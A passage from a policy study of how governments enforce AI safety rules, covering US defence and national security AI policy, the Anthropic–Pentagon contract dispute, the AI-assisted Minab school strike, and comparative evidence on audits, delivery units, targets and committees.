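National security systems in any agency are exempt from the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also leaves all AI within the intelligence agencies out of the public inventory, and the statute behind the inventory exempts the Defense Department altogether. Software that screens applicants for civilian jobs at the Pentagon could therefore be subject to all the minimum practices and still never appear in the inventory.

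OMB's reasons, in its 2024 reply to public comments, were mostly legal. President Biden's 2023 order required it to leave national security systems to a separate memorandum, and the Advancing American AI Act did not cover the intelligence agencies. Some commenters also opposed any public inventories on security grounds, because hostile governments and criminals could use them to choose targets. That risk is a good reason to keep an entry secret, but it doesn't explain why a secret system should need less testing, and OMB did not claim that secret systems do.

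Other commenters worried that an agency could exempt an immigration or policing tool by pointing to some small national security purpose. OMB answered that the law limits the grounds for the national security label and that systems carrying it must meet strict cybersecurity controls. Those controls protect a system from intruders, but they would not reveal if a face-matching model often picked the wrong person.

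Other governments define their exclusions differently. Britain's transparency standard exempts whole organisations, such as the intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes, whoever runs the system. Canada's directive excludes some organisations and some purposes. Excluding an organisation is simple but exempts even its harmless office software, while excluding a purpose invites disputes about tools that have both excluded and covered uses.

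### Five principles and a directive on weapons

The Defense Department was not short of principles. It adopted five in February 2020, ten months before President Trump's order for the civilian agencies. They require its AI to be:

- Responsible: people use judgement and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to limit unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand how the system works and can audit its data and methods.
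- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

A 2021 memorandum reaffirmed the principles, and the 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* gave offices tasks for carrying them out. The Department of the Air Force summarises the pathway's themes as governance, workforce development, lifecycle management, and collaboration.

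The principles came closest to being binding in January 2023, when the department rewrote Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Under the new version, any AI in such a weapon must follow the responsible AI plan, according to GovConWire's *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that including those policies was part of the reason for the rewrite. Weapons must go through rigorous testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

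The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a person, who then fires an ordinary missile, probably falls outside it.

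Auditors found basic steps missing at the Department of Defense, even though a military department should find a central rule easier to carry out, since its secretary can give orders that a budget office cannot. In June 2020 the department's inspector general recommended that it set up a way to count its AI projects accurately. GAO reported in 2022 that a preliminary list contained 685 projects but left out classified ones. In 2023 GAO found that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not fully defined who belonged to its AI workforce. These audits covered lists, contracts and staff, and don't establish whether any weapon in service is traceable or governable.

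The department has since weakened the office best placed to find out. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s to judge weapons independently of the people developing them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46.

### The 2024 memorandum and its list of prohibited uses

Biden issued a separate memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The White House's official text, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was addressed to the secretaries of state and defence, the attorney general and other agency heads. A companion framework contained the working rules, which were more specific than anything in the 2020 principles.

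The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to make final decisions on asylum claims. They could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously for that purpose and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

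Besides the bans, the rules also listed high-impact uses, which included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, and labelling somebody a suspected terrorist. A high-impact system needed a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and human oversight. Each agency had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and send the White House a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses.

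The framework copied much of the civilian system, including the power to waive safeguards. The main difference was that the public could not see the inventory. A reporter could compare two published lists and catch Homeland Security relabelling a licence plate reader, but only officials with access could do the same for an intelligence agency. The public therefore does not know how many systems the agencies listed, changed or stopped.

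OMB's 2025 memoranda for civilian agencies left national security systems to Defense Department guidance, as Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) noted. NSM-25 formally stayed in force for another 14 months.

### A strategy for removing obstacles

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War. The heading of its passage on "responsible AI" replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" (Department of War, 2026). The passage covers ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on military use, but does not mention the five principles. Elsewhere the strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

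The strategy has many of the implementation mechanisms that AI principles usually lack. Seven priority projects each have one accountable leader, report progress monthly and must give a first demonstration within six months. Funding depends on measured use of AI, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a funding review. The newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release.

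The strategy also aims to remove clearance points. Hegseth lists test and evaluation, certification and security approvals among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. This is a sensible way to get a programme past 70 approvals. But the five principles, the 2022 plan and Directive 3000.09 are all internal policy, so the strategy's wording would presumably allow the board to waive parts of them.

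Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the department's policy on human control, but warns that commanders may interpret it differently or ignore it. The strategy also orders the department's digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach, so a principle can lose its force without anyone withdrawing it.

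The president then replaced the 2024 rules. On 5 June, NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers.

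| Instrument | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five ethical principles (2020) | Not expressly withdrawn; absent from the 2026 strategy |
| Implementation plan (2022) | Subject to the order to align existing guidance with the strategy |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Rewrite due by 3 September; no new version known to be public |
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Rescinded on 5 June |
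| New policy for AI in national security systems | Due by 3 September |

*Defence and national security AI rules after NSPM-11.*

Some of the old content survives in a more general form. NSPM-11 bars the use of AI to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It also calls for a new governance policy as consistent with the civilian one as appropriate, which could bring back something like the high-impact category. But NSPM-11 does not list prohibited uses or mention nuclear weapons or civilian casualty estimates.

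EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, places it among signs that the administration has become more cautious about AI. Both readings have some support, because the memorandum tightens control over suppliers and calls for more testing but drops specific limits on what the government itself may do. The update to Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year, could support either reading. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid update might compress testing or curtail human judgement, and asked how the department would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026).

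### Anthropic and limits set by contract

While the government was loosening its own rules, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two limits in its Pentagon contract. It would not let the models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The January strategy required "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts within 180 days, but Anthropic refused to drop the limits. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the military six months to switch, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* describes how the Minab strike soon drew more attention to the military's use of such software.

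Unlike the department's principles, the contract set limits on particular uses, and an outside party wanted to enforce them. But a supplier usually can't watch what a customer does on a classified network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A supplier can refuse to sign a contract, but it may never learn that a customer has broken the terms.

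The Pentagon can also switch suppliers. Hegseth had already announced that Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would run on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. A limit that one supplier insists on protects the public only if the other suppliers insist on it too or the Pentagon can't manage without that supplier.

The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, not Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces fight. Troops who depend on a system also need to know that its maker can't switch it off during an operation, and NSPM-11 forbids any company from having that ability. But a promise not to use a model for mass surveillance limits what the customer uses it for without letting the company switch it off.

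NSPM-11 makes the outcome of such a dispute a general rule. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including work they do as subcontractors. Exceptions can last at most a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, now out of government, describes the memorandum as "all about trust". A supplier that wants to restrict military use now risks losing all its national security work. This rule is binding and works against the limits suppliers set, while civilian agencies get mostly voluntary advice on writing safeguards into contracts.

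"Any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, so Congress could change them. Days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States. Both bans resemble ones in the rescinded framework and, if enacted, would be outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. However, the bill does not define the human judgement it requires, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote.

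### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. Counts of the dead vary. A UN mission put the total at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

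The military was choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Officials cited in Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said it identified top-priority targets and helped match weapons to them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Palantir had built Claude into Maven and that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

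Press accounts of what went wrong rely heavily on unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons for blaming a machine or a colleague. They agree that the intelligence was old:

- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school on the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target.
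- The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other.
- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.
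- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. It also reported that investigators blamed staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, recounts. The headline goes further than the findings, which list AI as one cause of several.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

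Petraeus and Bloomberg could both be right. A person can approve a strike and still rely too much on the software that proposed it, as a busy fraud investigator may do with flagged claims. If an analyst needs three hours to check a target against recent images, 1,000 targets need 3,000 hours, or 125 analysts working 24 hours without a break. Armed forces prepare many targets before a war, so they could have done much of that checking earlier. But requiring human approval seems unlikely to help if the approver sees only the old information.

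Semafor's account suggests that a slower process without AI might not have spared the school, because the error was in the records. However, someone with more time might have followed up the analyst's note and the ignored alerts.

The 2024 framework was still formally in force that day, including its limits on using AI to estimate civilian casualties. Nobody has published evidence of whether the department applied it to Maven. Even if it did, a warning that staff can click past is weaker than a rule that the software enforces. The platform could, for example, block any fixed target whose latest image is more than 90 days old unless a named commander signs an exception. This check needs only a machine-readable date, just as CISA's needs only a version number. It would slow some strikes, and commanders would object, but a building that has stood for years will rarely need attacking within the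 hour.

The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg then reported that the inquiry's report had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers were holding it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November (Newsweek, November 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether Maven displayed a warning about this target, who dismissed it, or how long anyone spent looking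 at the site.

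## What the cases show about coordination models

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it followed its own AI rules at Minab, because it holds both the rules and the evidence. In the other cases too, departments hold much of the evidence about their own conduct, which limits what we can learn from comparing the cases.

| Case | The centre's power | Systems covered | Who checks | What follows a breach | Measured result |
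|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mandates, 2019 to 2022 | Presidential orders and a statute, without money | Civilian agencies' AI, apart from research and common commercial products | No routine check; GAO and outside researchers later | Nothing specified | 12 of 45 duties confirmed |
| US minimum practices, 2024 to 2026 | OMB order with a deadline | AI that agencies class as high-impact | The agency itself; OMB receives waivers | The agency must stop using the system; no penalty if it carries on | Veterans Affairs filled in its entries and stopped using 4 of 94 systems; five departments gave no reply |
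| UK transparency records | Government policy, linked to approval of new spending | Tools that deal with the public or significantly influence decisions about them | Central digital team reads drafts | Embarrassment, perhaps a harder budget request | 7 records in March 2024, 125 in April 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Treasury Board directive, with duties set by a score | Tools that make or support decisions about particular people | The department, its chosen reviewers and anyone who reads the form | Wide powers on paper; no known penalty | No compliance rate |
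| Dutch register and audits | Policy without a legal duty; an independent auditor | High-risk AI and other impactful algorithms | Court of Audit, about three algorithms a year | Questions in parliament | 3 of 9 algorithms passed; 22 of 433 AI systems registered |
| US cybersecurity directives | Statutory power to order repairs | Listed flaws in civilian agencies' systems | Monitoring tools and CISA's own scans | Disconnect the machine; no fine | 69% of critical flaws fixed on time under a 2015 directive |
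| US defence principles | Command within the department; presidential memoranda | Military and national security AI | The department's testers; auditors | Unclear; a board can waive internal rules | None published for systems in use |

*The seven cases compared.*

The cases cannot be ranked by their results, because each result measures something different. Only the Dutch audits and the cybersecurity scans had outsiders inspect a department's systems. The other figures are mostly counts of documents, or of what departments wrote in them.

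### Failures that recur

Departments often did not know whether a rule covered them. American agencies could not find out whether they had to produce a plan for regulating AI, and British departments waited ten months for the policy that defined which tools needed a record. Clear scope helps, but it was not enough for the AI in Government Act, which named the responsible offices and set deadlines that they missed.

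In every case except cybersecurity, the department that would bear a duty has a large say in whether it applies. The department decides whether its tool is high-impact, how many points it scores, or whether it serves national security. This can go wrong even when departments act in good faith. Three Dutch organisations, for example, put fingerprint-comparison AI into three different risk categories. CISA avoids the problem by deciding for everyone which flaws are serious, and a monitoring tool then finds those flaws on the machines.

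Nearly every case had a staff shortage, from unfilled digital jobs in Britain to the Pentagon's halved testing office. Penalties were even rarer than adequate staffing. The only fine came from the Dutch data protection authority, under privacy law rather than an AI rule. The toughest consequence in any of the AI rules is the American requirement to stop using a non-compliant system, but the agency that broke the rule has to carry it out.

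Cybersecurity has the best record, but it differs from the other cases in four ways. A statute requires agencies to comply, tools check the work, suppliers provide the fixes, and the centre had monitoring in place before it set deadlines. Because all four were present, it is unclear from this case which of them mattered. The cases also differed in political timing. American agencies did much better with orders when the person who issued them was still in office at the deadline, whatever the orders' legal form.

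### Similar measures, different outcomes

Seven cases are few, so research on other governments is useful. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 empirical studies of public bodies trying to use AI responsibly, selected from 1,301 documents. It identifies 75 interventions, including audits, ethics boards, training courses and tools that explain a model's output, and records the setting, people's responses and the outcome for each.

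Similar measures had different outcomes in different places. In Spain and the Netherlands, where regulation and capacity were stronger, audits led organisations to act early and improved accountability. In a Finnish setting with fragmented organisations, audits turned into symbolic compliance that let outsiders see more without making anyone more accountable.

The results of impact assessments varied over time as well as between places. The three relevant studies, from Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, found that transparency and privacy improved while teams were designing their systems. These gains shrank during implementation because organisations put documentation before action. According to the review, Canada's directive also increased transparency, but weak enforcement and poor integration into departments led to biased testing.

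Greater transparency was the most common intended result, with 26 instances. Accountability improved in 14 instances and failed in 28. Ethics boards let people deliberate but often had no authority to act on their conclusions, and one Finnish board started too late to have much influence on the system it was meant to guide. Some training courses backfired, and staff trusted the AI more and checked it less.

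Gagua and colleagues conclude that a measure works when it becomes part of an organisation's roles and everyday routines, which they call organisational embeddedness. This fits the cases but comes close to being circular, because staff acting on an assessment is both one sign that it has become routine and the outcome to be explained. Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer many of the mechanisms because the original studies did not state them. Nine of the 21 studies are from Scandinavia, and the counts show how often something appeared, not how large its effect was.

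Other reviews show that researchers have measured little. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, reviewed 24 articles, eight of which mentioned no concrete governance mechanism. Of the 24, nine reported partial success, one reported failure, and 14 did not assess outcomes. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies and consulted 21 experts. They call responsible AI frameworks "largely aspirational" because the frameworks overlook the state of government data. A department with incomplete records cannot test convincingly for bias, even if it is committed to fairness.

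The OECD, which compares policies across mostly rich countries, reached a partly different diagnosis in 2025. Its *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* identifies skills gaps as the most common problem and also lists poor data, a lack of practical guidance and weak measurement of results. But it also criticises governments for treating most AI as if it were high-risk, with requirements so heavy that they put officials off harmless projects. It cites an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that only 2% of the policy initiatives in an international database matched their requirements to the level of risk.

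The cases give this complaint limited support. Canada scales its duties to a score, and American agencies put only about one use in eight in the high-impact category. The OECD is also mainly asking why governments don't use more AI, not whether they use it safely. But it usefully points out that vague rules can leave cautious officials afraid to try anything while less cautious ones go ahead with no safeguards.

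### Delivery units

A head of government who wants departments to act on a priority can set up a delivery unit, a small team that uses data to track a few of the leader's goals and presses the officials responsible. Tony Blair's government in Britain made the idea famous in the early 2000s. *The Role of Delivery Approaches in Education Systems Reform* (Bell, Leaver and colleagues, 2023) counted 152 schemes of this kind in 80 countries, nearly all organised as units.

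Bell and colleagues studied delivery units for schools in Ghana, Jordan, Pakistan and, more briefly, Sierra Leone. The units were fairly good at focusing ministries on the leader's priorities and getting central bodies to work together. They did much less to change what happened locally, where officials often answered to several superiors and lacked the money or authority to respond. High-pressure meetings worked best for things a ministry can supply and count, such as textbooks and new buildings. Most units faded when the leader left or the donor's money ran out. Bell and colleagues did not compare delivery units with other ways of improving schools, so they neither recommend nor reject them.

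The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that if a unit stays open after losing its influence, ministers may wrongly believe that somebody is still watching their programmes. A central AI team that kept updating its dashboard after the prime minister had lost interest would create the same danger. Many units don't last that long. Dunton (2017), in *New research*, reports the institute's finding that governments were closing units almost as quickly as they created them.

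The best test of this kind of pressure comes from Punjab, in Pakistan. *Command and Can't Control* (Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues, 2025) examines a scheme that covered 52,000 public schools from 2011 to 2018. Inspectors independent of the local education managers made unannounced monthly visits to each school. If a local group of about 20 schools fell below a set level on a measure such as teacher attendance, the monthly report showed it in red and the official in charge faced a reprimand. The chief minister chaired all 39 of the top-level meetings. Few central AI teams will ever have data or political backing this good.

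The researchers used the cut-off as a natural experiment, since groups of schools just below it got a red flag and nearly identical groups just above it did not. More flags made almost no difference. Enough extra flags to more than double the average increased teacher attendance the following year by about a tenth of a percentage point, or about 400 of the province's 400,000 teachers. Test scores and school facilities did not noticeably improve either. Flagged areas got about $60 more per school in their annual budgets, but there was no sign that schools spent more.

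A school group might turn red because two teachers had flu, then lose the flag a month later when they were back at work. Schools without a flag recovered from bad months in the same way. Senior officials saw only that red areas turned green after a stern meeting, so the scheme looked successful to them. A central AI office could make the same mistake if it named the ten departments with the worst inventories and then took credit for their improvement.

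Because the study measures the effect of additional flags, it cannot fully rule out that the scheme's existence made every official work harder. Gulzar and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would fit the results only if officials' effort did not affect how schools did. They find it more plausible that officials did not respond to the reprimands.

From 1998, and especially between 2000 and 2004, hospitals in England's National Health Service, by contrast, had numerical targets with deadlines, backed by rewards and sanctions. According to *Use of Targets to Improve Health System Performance*, results improved in the areas the targets covered, most clearly waiting times. The other parts of the United Kingdom did not adopt this approach and saw no similar trend. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after figure for England alone, although three neighbouring health systems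 are a small control group.

Pressure worked in England but not in Punjab. One possible reason is that English managers faced real rewards and sanctions, while civil service rules limited senior managers in Punjab mostly to issuing reprimands. Another is that English hospitals may have had more power to fix what the targets measured. The two studies can't separate these explanations, and both may be right.

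### Committees and shared targets

Governments often respond to a problem that crosses departments by forming a committee. For *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?* (2016), Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert interviewed members of three such committees in the German federal government. They distinguished positive coordination, in which ministries draft and negotiate a policy together, from negative coordination, in which one ministry writes a draft and the others check it for threats to their own areas of responsibility.

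Only the immigration group, which two ministries led jointly, coordinated in the positive way, and it had not yet produced its strategy. In the groups on climate adaptation and raw materials, one ministry led and the others protected their own areas of responsibility. Someone involved in the raw materials group said that members exchanged information but "you don't discuss the reasonableness" of each other's work. If a council of AI officers worked this way, the interior ministry could describe its face recognition system without any colleague asking whether it should be in use. The study covers three groups and did not examine whether their policies worked.

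Evidence from Norway is more encouraging. *Explaining Coordination Quality in Public Service Delivery* surveyed 1,417 managers in 259 local governments and found that they rated coordination as better where their government used more tools to promote it. But these are managers' opinions, collected once, and only about a quarter of those invited completed the survey. The link could also run the other way, since governments that already cooperate well may set up more working groups.

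From 2012 to 2017, New Zealand's Results Programme made groups of agencies jointly responsible for ten public targets, on problems such as reoffending and infant immunisation. Agencies reported progress every six months, and according to Development Asia (2018), their chief executives' assessments shifted from individual to collective responsibility. *Determined to succeed* reports that outcomes improved on all ten problems. ANZSOG (2017), a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, lists specific measures, public reporting and collective responsibility among the features that contributed.

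These results deserve some caution. The finding that all ten improved comes from the State Services Commission, a central agency that also employed a co-author of *Interagency Performance Targets* (Scott and Boyd, 2017). A government picks problems for a programme like this because they look bad, and some would probably have improved anyway, as the flagged schools in Punjab did. Development Asia also lists as problems poorly specified targets and strong incentives for ministers and officials not to act in the collective interest. In 2018 the government announced that the programme would not continue in that form (New Zealand Public Service Commission, 2018).

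### How each coordination model holds up

Orders have the best evidence behind them, but they work only when the centre can name the action it wants, check from outside whether it has happened, and direct the order at somebody able to do it. Software repairs meet all three conditions, and hospital waiting times come fairly close. Punjab had a clear goal and excellent inspection, but the officials under pressure could do little about the causes. The American AI rules of 2024 to 2026 are weaker on inspection, so an agency can comply by changing a label.

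Departments reliably disclose their AI systems when required to. The number of British records rose steeply, and transparency is also the most common gain in Gagua's review. The evidence that disclosure changes conduct is much weaker. The same review found that staff or citizens who could see how a system worked but not interpret what they saw tended to trust it too much. Disclosure is still inexpensive, covers many systems, and gives auditors and journalists something to check. A government also needs a list of its AI systems to use any of the other models well.

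Councils are the weakest coordination model for enforcement. They can spread methods and templates, and the Norwegian survey suggests that managers value such arrangements. But members have little reason to challenge each other when they expect to be challenged in return. New Zealand's groups did better, according to the country's own government, but unlike ordinary councils, they had public targets and their chief executives' appraisals were at stake.

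Control of money and purchasing is the hardest model to judge, because no government has tested it properly on AI safety. Britain's spending condition comes closest, but the press and Parliament were pressuring departments at the same time. In theory the model should be strong, since a department that wants a new system has to ask for the money first. But it misses systems already in use, and a budget office needs to know what it is paying for. The OECD reports that only 15% of its members have a framework for public investment in AI.

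External audit produces the most reliable facts. Dutch auditors found contracts with no terms on the algorithm and systems with no privacy assessment, problems that no department had disclosed in a register. But auditors test few systems, and every algorithm that failed in 2022 stayed in use. American agencies have also been slow to act on GAO's AI recommendations. Audits show ministers what to fix but have little effect unless the ministers want to fix it.

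### Staffing, and what the measures count

One could argue that these models hardly matter and that well-staffed agencies comply under any of them, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Workforce capacity was the most common contextual factor in Gagua's review, with 33 mentions. Seventeen of Peters's 24 studies reported a lack of technical or ethical skills as a barrier, and the OECD cites a survey in which 70% of British government bodies said the same. The OECD also describes a vicious circle in which a department without experts cannot tell which experts to hire or judge what a supplier is selling.

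Results also vary widely within a single model. Three Dutch algorithms passed a test that six others failed. Under the same American deadline, Veterans Affairs filled in its safeguard entries for 90 systems, while NASA's inventory still had gaps even though it had only one high-impact system.

That last comparison also counts against the sceptic, because NASA has no shortage of engineers. Many of the large civilian agencies that left their AI inventories incomplete had fixed most of their critical software flaws on time a few years earlier, when DHS was scanning their systems. The comparison is imperfect because security teams have their own budgets and routines, but it suggests that outside checking makes a difference even among similar agencies. Staffing and enforcement probably matter at different steps. Enforcement can get a department with very few staff to list its systems, but testing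 them also requires testers.

Most of the measures also count documents rather than harm avoided. The benefits department with the faulty fraud model could publish a transparency record, complete an impact assessment and appoint an AI officer, and still wrongly stop just as many payments. Each of those steps would count as progress in one of the seven cases. Even the cybersecurity figures count repairs rather than break-ins prevented.

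Avoided harm is difficult to measure because a bad system that never launches leaves no victims to count, but it can be done. The English hospital study compared patients' waiting times in a place with the policy and in places without it. A government could do the same with wrongly stopped payments by introducing a safeguard in some benefit offices a year before the others. None of the four governments in the seven cases appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence can show which models get departments to comply more often, but not which ones make AI safer.

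### When departments adapt the rules themselves

Bottom-up scholars would expect people who deliver a service to carry out a rule better if they can fit it to their work. Several studies in Gagua's review support this. Staff in a Finnish municipality adapted explanations of an AI system for different audiences. In Denmark, discussions among staff shifted the focus of a child protection project from saving money to the ethics of protecting children. Elsewhere, local experts contributed knowledge that made prediction models fairer.

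Punjab offers some support too. An earlier version of *Command and Can't Control* reports that the central flags had no appreciable effect, while head teachers could have a significant one. Bell and colleagues observe that designers of delivery units mostly started from the leader's policy and worked down, rather than asking what frontline staff needed from the centre. Peters concludes that governments need both central rules and local adaptation.

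But although the finding about head teachers shows that good local managers matter, it doesn't show that more freedom would make weak ones good. The freedom may also go to the wrong people. Gagua and colleagues found that authority often drifted to developers and data scientists, who settled questions of fairness while writing code because nobody else understood the system or had a clear role. In one Danish case, a team moved a financial AI model into healthcare without adapting it. A nurse or caseworker with local knowledge would have had little chance to object.

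Local adaptation works best when the people adapting a rule share its aim and somebody can see the result. Staff who explain a system to residents soon find out if the explanation fails. A department deciding whether its own surveillance tool is high-impact gets no such feedback, and it may lose something it values if it answers honestly. Homeland Security's directive of September 2026, which lets its chief AI officer waive the department's own bans, is also a local adaptation.

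## How a central body could enforce one safety commitment

Suppose a government adopts a single AI safety commitment: no department uses a high-impact system until it has passed an independent test, and the government can halt any such system. A central body can't enforce this until it has defined four of the terms. For the benefits department's fraud model, the definitions might be:

- High-impact: the score can lead an official to stop somebody's payments.
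- Independent: the testers work for neither the fraud unit nor the supplier.
- Passed: in a random sample of claims, investigators confirm at least half of the model's flags.
- Halted: within one working day, no new score reaches an investigator and a person reads the claims.

The department should help choose the pass mark because it knows the harm a wrong flag can do. The central body should finalise the mark before anyone sees the results.

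### Which bodies and systems the commitment covers

The central body needs the power to specify in a binding text which organisations and systems the commitment covers. CISA has this power for software repairs because a statute defines which agencies must comply. The American agencies that couldn't find out whether they had to produce a plan for regulating AI had no such text.

A binding rule can still leave out the systems that matter most. Japan's rule for its ministries, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (Japan's Digital Agency, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. The fraud model produces a score, so the rule would not apply to it. The guideline only calls it desirable for ministries to manage the risks of other kinds of AI. It also excludes systems that handle sensitive information about national security or public order.

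Independent regulators are a harder case because a government that could switch off the privacy regulator's software could also disrupt an investigation into itself. Canada dealt with this by exempting the Privacy Commissioner and the Auditor General from its directive. A law could instead require regulators to pass the same test but let a body that ministers don't control check and halt their systems.

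In a federal country, the national government usually can't give orders to a state police force. Where it provides the money, it can refuse to pay for untested systems, and it can offer its own testers free of charge. Unless the states adopt the commitment themselves, it covers only the national government, and ministers should say so. Even in Japan, which isn't a federation, the guideline only expresses the hope that local governments will consult it.

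### Finding the systems

To find AI systems that departments have left off their lists, a central body needs access to records kept for other purposes, such as contracts, invoices, cloud accounts and network logs. CISA uses monitoring tools to collect this kind of evidence about software flaws. The Dutch algorithm register relies on organisations to report their own systems, and it listed few of the AI systems that auditors later counted.

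Departments also get AI through updates to software they did not buy as AI. At a July 2026 meeting of the expert board that advises Japanese ministries on AI, a member described a survey of about 50 companies. Some 64% admitted that they did not fully know how they used AI themselves, and about 87% admitted the same about their outside partners, according to the minutes (Digital Agency of Japan, *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, 2026). Officials replied that ministries' IT offices monitor such services and probably know what staff use, but that checks needed to continue.

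A central body can estimate how many AI systems departments have failed to list by checking their list against invoices. Suppose departments list 400 systems, and a separate search of invoices finds 100, of which 80 are on the departments' list. That list then probably contains about 80% of all systems, which puts the total near 500. The true total is likely to be higher, because free tools leave no invoice and are also easy to leave off a list.

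### Deciding which systems are high-impact

The central body needs the power to overrule a department's rating of its own system. Departments in the United States and Canada rate their own systems, and Homeland Security's exemptions show the risk of letting them do so.

In Japan, each ministry's chief AI officer makes the final decision on whether an AI project is high-risk. A short questionnaire covers what the work is, who will use the system, and whether staff judge the output before acting on it. If errors could do serious harm, the project is probably high-risk. For less sensitive work, a staff check can lower the rating, so a tool that sends email replies by itself rates as high-risk, while one that only drafts them may not. *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026), the Digital Agency's minutes of a March meeting, records a board member's worry that leaving so much to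 individual officers would produce different answers in different ministries. Officials replied that there were still few high-risk projects and they would refine the criteria as cases accumulated.

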